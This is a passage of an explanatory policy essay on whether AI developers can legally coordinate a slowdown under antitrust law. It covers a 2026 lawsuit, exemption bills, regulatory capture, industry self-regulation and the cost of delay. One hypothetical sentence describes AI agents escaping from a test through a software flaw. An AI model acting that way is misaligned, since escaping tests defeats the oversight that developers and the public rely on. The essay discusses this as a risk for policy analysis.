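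An episode in California shows why officials were suspicious. In early 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then said they could equip those models with their own technology. They settled the federal case in autumn 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and required them to license their patents free of charge.

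An AI pause would delay a product that might be dangerous, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed the remedy. But a safety agreement between developers could easily delay a remedy too. Suppose four companies develop a monitoring system together and agree to introduce it only when all of them are ready. A company that could start in March waits until October for the slowest, and nobody loses customers to a safer rival in the meantime. A better agreement would set a minimum standard that any member could exceed at any time.

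### Four arrangements under the same law

Felstead's analysis of safety cooperation suggests that the risk of breaking competition law increases roughly as the companies give up more of their freedom to decide what to build and sell.

| Arrangement | What each company still decides for itself | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability reports | Whether and when to build and release its models | Low, if the reports omit commercial plans |
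| Common tests | What to do about the results | Fairly low, if the tests are objective |
| A shared auditor whose findings trigger pauses | Very little after a relevant model fails | Substantial, with some chance of rule-of-reason review |
| A contract between developers to pause | Very little after a relevant model fails | Highest, with a serious danger of per se illegality |

If one company tells another that its AI agents escaped from a test through a flaw in some common software, both can repair the flaw and neither has to sell less. The warning becomes legally riskier if it also mentions prices or the next release date, because competitors could use those details to coordinate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concludes that joint work can benefit consumers and build trust between developers if they follow the right antitrust procedures. But ProMarket, a publication on competition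 policy, argues that an alliance of large companies that share sensitive information about AI security could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. He said the forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, but his account is plausible because a company's lawyers are more likely to be blamed for a lawsuit than for a useful conversation that never took place.

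Competitors can usually develop common tests and standards legally, and they often do. The danger is that they will design a test to exclude somebody. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The court refused them immunity from antitrust law. AI developers would face less legal risk if outside experts helped to write the tests and each company decided for itself whether to release a model that failed.

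With a shared auditor, they would give up that freedom, as company B did in the earlier example when A's model Heron failed its test. Separate contracts with the auditor would not necessarily protect the companies, because each would sign knowing that the others were doing the same, much as the film distributors did. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend than a direct contract, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the result. But one company's failed test would still stop another's product.

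A contract between the developers raises the clearest competition-law concern, because they would promise one another to stop research, development and supply. Without a new law, the only version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that raises little concern is the one that relies on public pressure alone.

### A credible pause is easy to prove in court

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause credible also prove the companies made an agreement. A plaintiff's lawyer could present firm commitments, notices of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating as evidence. If the companies remove these features to reduce the legal risk, they return to promises nobody can verify.

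Companies might try to avoid breaking competition law by publishing conditional policies like Anthropic's. One company can do this without agreeing to anything. But if its rivals published matching promises and they all then slowed down, a court might treat the first policy as an invitation and the others as acceptances, which together would make an agreement.

The developers' own arguments for coordination would also count against them. They have said that competition would badly hurt any company that slowed down alone, and courts may infer an agreement when a company does something that would make little sense unless its rivals were doing it too. The more convincingly the companies describe this competitive pressure, the harder it would be for them to explain a simultaneous slowdown as independent decisions.

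### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers filed a class action on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

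The plaintiffs say the deal began to take shape in July with the employees' letter, and that the companies made most of it in public on 12 September, when all four leaders endorsed a slower pace. In their view, an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers by making their subscriptions less valuable.

The theory has some basis, because the statements were public, close together and about the same proposal, and the 1939 cinema case shows that competitors can reach an agreement without negotiating. Altman also wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting work, which the plaintiffs could present as a promise to go ahead together. OpenAI could reply that he was talking about building confidence in its own safety practices, and that he wanted common requirements to come from a federal framework.

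But endorsing a goal is not a promise to carry it out, and the four leaders did not publicly settle how much to slow down, when to start or how to measure it. The July letter is even weaker evidence of an agreement, because it asked the government to support an international effort. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly seek government action, though this protection would not cover a private deal made at the same time.

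The subscribers would also have trouble proving that they lost anything. A prosecutor can win a criminal price-fixing case without showing that the conspirators carried out their plan, but private plaintiffs must prove an injury to collect damages. OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models in November, so the plaintiffs would have to show that even better ones would have been available without the alleged agreement, and estimate how much more those models would have been worth. They could seek a court order against a future slowdown, but they would need to show a real threat of harm.

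No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. A quick dismissal would not show that a real pause was lawful, since the judge might find only that the companies had not agreed to one.

### The dispute over an exemption

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the idea of a waiver by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing companies cooperate.

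By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies wanted a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. The administration does support some cooperation. Just Security reports that in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

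Senators' views on an antitrust exemption do not divide neatly by party. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under one. But Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in July to provide a limited exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

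The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a November survey of antitrust experts with a wide range of political views. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. One feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes only a handful of answers and does not claim that the group is representative.

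One of these experts thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. If so, guidance would help with shared tests and reports but could do little for a pause. The survey question covered both modest cooperation and agreements to slow down, so we cannot tell from an expert's opposition to an exemption whether that expert thought current law would allow a pause.

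### Legal ways to cooperate

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. The main options differ in whether they cover a pause and whether they protect companies from private lawsuits.

| Option | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection from private lawsuits |
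|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and FTC | It could explain how the agencies would treat one | None |
| A business review letter from the Justice Department | It could address one specific plan | None |
| The 1993 law on joint research | No | Rule-of-reason review, and single damages if the companies notify the agencies |
| The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | No | An exemption for sharing certain information and assistance |
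| The Schiff-Banks bill | Yes, for listed security risks | A defence, if the companies can prove they qualify |
| A law requiring developers to pause | Yes | Companies that obey it are not conspiring |

The agencies had general guidelines for cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), so his suspicion of an exemption may not extend to new guidance. In 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked them to address AI safety and security directly. The Mercatus Center proposed a presumption in favour of genuine AI research ventures reasonably limited to work such as research and testing.

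The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the guidelines presumed a research venture to be lawful if at least three other independent efforts had the means and incentive to do similar research. An agreement has to include nearly all the frontier developers to slow a race, and if all of them joined, no comparable efforts would be left outside it.

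In a business review, a company describes a plan and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Just Security criticises the process for often taking months. Officials can speed it up when they want to. In March 2020, the Justice Department and FTC said they would aim to answer pandemic-related requests about public health within a week of receiving the necessary information. But even if the Justice Department said it didn't intend to challenge a plan, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

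Informal approval offers even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend their scheme to prop up petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The developers that signed the White House Accord can probably meet to improve their safety controls, but the president's welcome of the Accord would not make it legally safe for them to use those meetings to agree on a slower pace.

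The 1993 research law could protect companies that jointly design tests or study a model's faults, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. In 2014, the agencies stated that antitrust should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The statement left too much uncertainty, so Congress passed the cybersecurity law 20 months later.

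The Schiff-Banks bill would extend this approach to AI and protect coordinated delays as well as information sharing. It covers six types of risk, including help with biological weapons, a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI, and self-improvement that creates one of the other dangers. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and prove that they had acted in good faith. Even if they had, the department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse.

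Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards. Its contributors helped to develop the proposal, so they are not neutral, but the conditions are demanding. A company would have to show that its exclusive purpose was to reduce the listed risks, which could be difficult if it was also short of computing power or behind on its next model. The bill would suit a response to a failed test better than a general slowdown meant to give society time to adjust.

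The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the companies an antitrust defence for what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national defence could try this without new legislation, though Trump has rejected calls to slow development.

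Felstead thinks a legal duty to pause would be the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Until Congress acts, companies can share safety information and develop common tests if they take reasonable precautions, but a binding agreement to pause would carry serious legal risk.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Union's main competition rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, applies to agreements that affect its market even if the companies are based elsewhere. It specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", which describes a pause even more directly than the American ban on restraints of trade. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* describes a tension between competition law, which protects rivalry between companies, and cooperation that could make AI safer.

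Article 101 also has a written exception. An agreement can be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause by every leading developer might fail the last condition, even if its benefits were large.

Two European decisions suggest how officials might approach an AI agreement. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, counting both the environmental benefits to society and the savings on customers' electricity bills. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because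 it had reported the cartel.

The washing-machine decision suggests that European officials might count benefits to people who never buy an AI service. The Commission's 2023 guidelines, however, generally require the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the customers the agreement harms. That overlap would be easy to show for a catastrophe that threatened everyone, but the companies would still need evidence that their pause reduced the danger. If they misjudged the law, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or $6 billion for a company with a turnover of $60 billion.

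## Would coordination entrench the companies that help write the rules?

Even if lawmakers made a joint slowdown legal, it might mainly benefit the companies that had asked for it. Officials know less about frontier AI than developers do, so they would rely on developers for advice about what to test and where to set limits. That reliance could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve an industry instead of the public. The rules executives recommended could keep competitors out even if AI did threaten human survival and the executives sincerely wanted to prevent that.

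Regulators can protect established companies for decades. Until 1978, a federal board decided which American airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join the major airlines and approved none.

### How safety rules can protect a lead

A joint limit can help leading companies keep their positions. In 1969, American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies no longer had to spend that money competing for one another's customers, and newcomers lost the quickest way to make a brand known. The economist Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that the market had been growing less concentrated before the ban but that this trend stopped afterwards.

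A limit on AI development could have a similar effect. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may reassure a leading company, but a company in fourth place wants the leaders to lose that advantage.

Safety rules can also raise rivals' costs. After Mattel recalled toys coated with lead paint in 2007, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Regulators later let Mattel use its own laboratories, with safeguards against pressure from management, while people who made wooden toys at home faced the cost of outside testing. Congress eased the requirement for very small manufacturers in 2011. If tests, paperwork and evaluators cost each AI developer $20 million a year, compliance would take 0.03% of revenue at a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion and 20% at one with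 $100 million.

A leader can also recommend tests that its own models already pass. Karpf accuses Amodei of wanting the government to mandate the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies, which would then have to change more than Anthropic. However, a company that sincerely wanted to spread a good practice would do the same.

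Developers of open-weight models might be unable to meet some safety requirements. Suppose a rule requires developers to block dangerous requests and withdraw any model that proves unsafe. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that publishes the parameters cannot, because users can remove the safeguards and keep their copies. Such a rule is not necessarily a sign of capture, because being unable to recall a dangerous model is a real safety problem. But it would favour closed developers even if the open model were harmless, so it should apply only to models with demonstrably dangerous capabilities.

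A rule aimed at foreign developers can also affect domestic ones. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft, saying this would discourage American companies from building on them. He cited Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, which had both used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

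### Who is making the accusation?

People who agree on little else suspect that AI companies ask for new rules to serve their own interests. Hanley and Rao, who want stronger action against monopolies, dismiss the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

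Sacks made the same charge after Amodei's September essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. Bloomberg reported that he also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, a description that overlooks Google. But he supported transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent.

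Smaller developers have a more specific complaint about the voluntary White House reviews of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The government did not publish the thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models. Early access can be a commercial advantage because partners can start building products or repairing their software before competitors do.

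The voluntary reviews seem to leave out open-weight models, but not all of their developers are relieved. Nolan explains that these developers would face fewer obstacles, which could help them catch up, but that they might lose customers to closed models that seem to have government approval.

Some critics are also powerful companies with their own interests. Techdirt quotes a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared tighter restrictions would cement Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead. Several of these companies made open models or sold hardware to businesses that used such models. Their interest in looser rules does not make them wrong, but officials who listened only to them could be captured just as easily.

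### Who may set the pace?

Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to more than any particular rule, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his self-interest. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wants development to slow down. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

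Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without that support, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the company employees they worked beside would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

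METR has published doubts about Anthropic's safety claims, which suggests that the comparison with Arthur Andersen is too harsh, at least so far. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A law could remove that dependence by guaranteeing access and requiring that evaluators be paid from a levy on all frontier developers.

Karpf would rather have regulators hold companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce the law strictly enough that the companies slow down on their own. This could work well for hacking, since the victims can complain and a court can assess the damage, but it would not work for extinction, for the reasons set out in Shavell's model. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey, one antitrust expert who opposed an exemption recommended regulating in advance instead, because developers had shown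 that their incentives did not ensure safety.

Even a wise and selfless company would lack the authority to decide how fast everyone else should get a technology that might cure or kill them. That authority belongs to elected legislators, even if they know little about AI. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that society must have a say, and he has asked for legislation rather than a private agreement. Companies may propose laws, but officials need enough expertise of their own to reject them.

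### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the American chemical industry's trade association began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents, but in its first decade the programme had no explicit penalties for members that didn't.

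In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. Members reduced their pollution, but more slowly than non-members. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox said he was sceptical of industry self-regulation, though he thought some strategies could solve its problems.

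His 2004 paper describes three of those problems. Companies with the worst records may be the most eager to join, because they gain most from the programme's reputation. Once they have joined, they may do less than they promised if nobody can tell. And any company can benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the expense to others.

King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, and dirty plants may be harder to clean up, so members' slower progress does not prove that the programme made them worse. But later research found, in several of its calculations, that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9% relative to similar non-members' plants. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report on the same programme,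 had already recommended giving government and the public a role as well.

Responsible Care is better evidence that self-regulation can be weak than that it shuts out newcomers. Members improved their reputations without having to do much, and outsiders could still compete. The comparable danger for AI is that a safety label would help companies avoid stricter laws.

### Why the nuclear operators did better

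The institute that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island had a better record. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend weeks at each plant roughly every two years and grade what they find. A company with a bad grade has to explain it to other companies' chief executives and may pay more for insurance. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement was not due to the institute alone.

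At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from other companies became much more persuasive after the regulator acted. The institute had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

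| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | White House Accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | The institute, with engineers from other plants | An auditor that each company hires |
| What a poor result costs | No explicit penalty | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and attention from the regulator | No explicit penalty |
| What the government can do | Enforce pollution laws, but not the programme's codes | Shut down a plant | Criticise a company, with no licence to withdraw |

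Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Amodei wants AI companies to think the same way, and wrote that each should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But if OpenAI had an accident, its competitors might hope to win its customers.

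Most nuclear operators at the time were regional monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so they lost little by helping one another. Hardly anyone was trying to enter the industry. The institute therefore shows that companies can police one another with a strong regulator behind them, but not whether they would treat newcomers fairly.

### Rules that newcomers could live with

Legislators can exempt small companies from most obligations, as California and New York do with their revenue thresholds. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the burden. For example, a bank might demand from a startup the same safety documents that the law requires from Google. Frazier recommends looking at what companies experience instead of assuming the exemptions work.

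Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. A threshold based on capability would cover that laboratory and leave out a large company that made only harmless models. It would also cover some small developers, but public funding could help pay for their tests.

Outsiders can write and run the tests, with advice from developers of different sizes, including publishers of open models. The government can also publish the rules, the companies' comments on them and the reasons for each decision. It may have to keep the questions in a bioweapons test secret, but it can disclose who has to take the test and what happens if a model fails. The nuclear institute kept its plant reports confidential, which encouraged operators to be frank. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold those reports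 from a campaign group. An AI regulator could also keep accident reports confidential to encourage frankness, and still make its rules and decisions public.

Defenders of a slowdown reply that the leaders would lose money too, but they would lose revenue, not necessarily profit. Suppose a six-month delay costs a leader $3 billion in sales but saves it $4 billion on training because its rivals are also waiting. The company ends up $1 billion better off. Cigarette companies benefited in much the same way when they no longer had to outspend one another on television advertising.

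Whether a limit protects the leading company therefore depends largely on the type of limit. If every company has to wait 90 days between models, their ranking may hardly change. If only models above a certain capability have to wait, the leader stops first and the others can catch up. This second design is harder to explain as an attempt to protect the leader, although it may create a new race among the companies just below the threshold.

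### Telling sincere restraint from moat-building

The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", which means building barriers that protect a business from competitors. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words, and we can roughly calculate how much better.

Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to want rules that keep out competitors. If a sincere company has a 90% chance of publishing an essay about safety and an insincere one has an 80% chance, reading the essay should raise our confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If a sincere company has a 60% chance of accepting an expensive delay by itself and an insincere one has a 20% chance, seeing the delay should raise our confidence from 50% to 75%.

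Anthropic has now accepted such a delay, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. Parekh explains that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At the invented figure of $2 billion for a month's lead, six weeks would cost nearly $3 billion. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or that a reputation for caution was worth more. The rise makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, though it could also mean that caution costs less than companies fear.

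We can also check whether a company supports the rules that would restrict it most. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it would lose little if a law required them. The proposed wait before a new model can help build its successor is a better test, because it would most restrict the companies whose AI contributes most to research. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, though The Straits Times reports that he said the period could grow. A sincere company that is afraid to hold back alone might do this, but so might one that doubts the law will pass. We would learn more from what Anthropic does when a bill with a 90-day wait is close to becoming law.

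Amodei's positions on state law and lawsuits count somewhat in his favour. A company trying to entrench itself would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected compliant companies from lawsuits, and he opposes both provisions. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's wider record mixed, saying that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances.

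Another useful test is whether companies keep the same position over time. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises companies for insisting throughout 2023 that they were "pro-regulation" and later changing their message. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This suggests his earlier support was not very firm. It is less clear that he wanted to keep out competitors, since a company with that aim would have had good reason to keep asking for licences.

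The motives of a law's supporters are not a reliable guide to whether the law is good. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they wanted the business. Similarly, a law could reduce the risk from AI even if some of its supporters were companies that stood to profit from it, and it could give those companies control of the market even if it was proposed entirely by people acting on principle.

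### When the fear of extinction concentrates power

The risk of extinction could also be used to justify letting very few people control AI, because if any developer might destroy humanity, three developers seem safer than thirty. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives this some support, since adding teams usually increases the danger. But a government that licensed only three companies would give enormous power to their owners and to whoever controlled the licences. If AI later did most of the world's work and much of its fighting, that group might be impossible to remove from power, which is one of the outcomes the safety policy was meant to prevent.

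A market without such rules may not stay competitive either. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each customer. A developer with 10 million customers needs $105 from each to cover its costs in a year, while one with 100 million needs only $15, so it can undercut the smaller company and still make money.

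Recursive self-improvement could strengthen this tendency. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The winner of an unregulated race might then have more power than any licensed company. A speed limit that applied to the leader would give competitors, courts and legislatures more time to respond.

Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that having fewer companies could improve safety by reducing the pressure to race, but they warn that concentration may increase regulatory capture. They recommend keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, fair prices and equal access.

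Rules can limit what developers may do without limiting who may be a developer. A rule that every model above a threshold must pass a test leaves room for any newcomer that can pass it. A fixed list of approved companies does not, and neither does a licence that officials can refuse without giving a reason. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can increase the concentration of power. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. The leading companies would then have to defend their rules regularly, with evidence about who had left the market and which dangers the rules had averted.

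## What would slower progress cost?

Rules that kept the market open to newcomers would still do harm if they delayed AI that could cure diseases or make people much richer. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

### The case against delay

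Opponents of delay point out that waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. If advanced AI would save some of them, people would die because of a pause, just as they do from badly tested drugs, although nobody could identify which deaths the pause had caused.

Lost growth could matter for a long time too. If AI would raise the growth of average income from 2% a year to 10%, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in every later year than without the delay. Investors have a more immediate worry, since Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

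The technology-policy scholar Adam Thierer defends a more general principle in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm would follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He warns that if governments make policy around the worst case, the best case will never happen. His favourite example is the internet, which American companies built in the 1990s without asking officials to approve each new service. Nobody could have listed its benefits beforehand, and regulators cannot count the inventions that a rule prevents.

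This is a good reason to leave most uses of AI alone. But Thierer's principle has an exception for serious harm, and dealing with problems as they appear only works if people can recover from them. So he mostly disagrees with those who fear extinction about whether their case is compelling.

### How soon would the benefits arrive?

Amodei's five to ten years is a forecast, and the evidence so far is encouraging but modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2025 trial of a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, patients with a fatal lung disease who took the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks.

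Testing and approving a new medical treatment often takes longer than discovering it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but trials and approval took another eleven months. Bostrom expects that even AI close to human level would not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people worldwide. Better AI could still shorten the process by helping researchers choose better candidates, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

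The evidence on growth is weaker. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years, but he based this on what models much weaker than today's could do. Growth of 10% a year would be unprecedented for a country that already has the best technology. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

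Someone who expects people to adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should not expect society to lose much from a short delay at the frontier. The loss is greatest if a much more capable model would transform medicine almost at once. But Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously also seems the most likely to threaten human survival. Anyone who assumes an extremely powerful AI when counting the benefits should assume the same AI when counting the risks.

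### Counting lives for a one-year delay

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent a quarter of these deaths, and a one-year delay at the frontier would postpone that benefit by exactly a year, the delay would result in 15.5 million additional deaths, or about 0.19% of the people now alive. Extinction would kall all of them, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it causes, in expectation, if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points.

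How demanding this is depends on the size of the risk:

| Estimated risk of extinction from AI | Share of the risk that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | Half |
| 3% (the AI experts' median) | About 6% |
| 10% (slightly below Hubinger's estimate) | About 2% |

Removing 2% or 6% of the risk seems a modest goal for a year of safety research, though halving it would take a remarkably productive year.

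The count leaves out several benefits of faster progress. AI might spare people illness and poverty as well as death. If it slowed ageing, the people it saved could live far longer than anyone does now. It might also protect them from other dangers.

Correcting other omissions would strengthen the case for delay. Most people who die are old. If those whom AI would save had ten years left on average, and the average person alive has 40, extinction would take four times as many years per person, and the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.05 points. Medicines held up by trials might also arrive less than a year late. The count also excludes future generations and catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship.

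### If future generations count

Including future generations changes the answer. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

But a delay would lose far less of this future than extinction, which would lose all of it. If the stars could support people for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a 1% risk of extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a ten-millionth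 of a percentage point.

This reasoning assumes that we should add up the value of all possible lives, including those of people who may never exist, without discounting later lives, and many people reject that assumption. The reasoning also gives priority to safety, not to delay itself. If a pause slightly increased existential risk, for example by making a permanent ban more likely, the same reasoning would be a case against pausing.

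Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. They must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this second case in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

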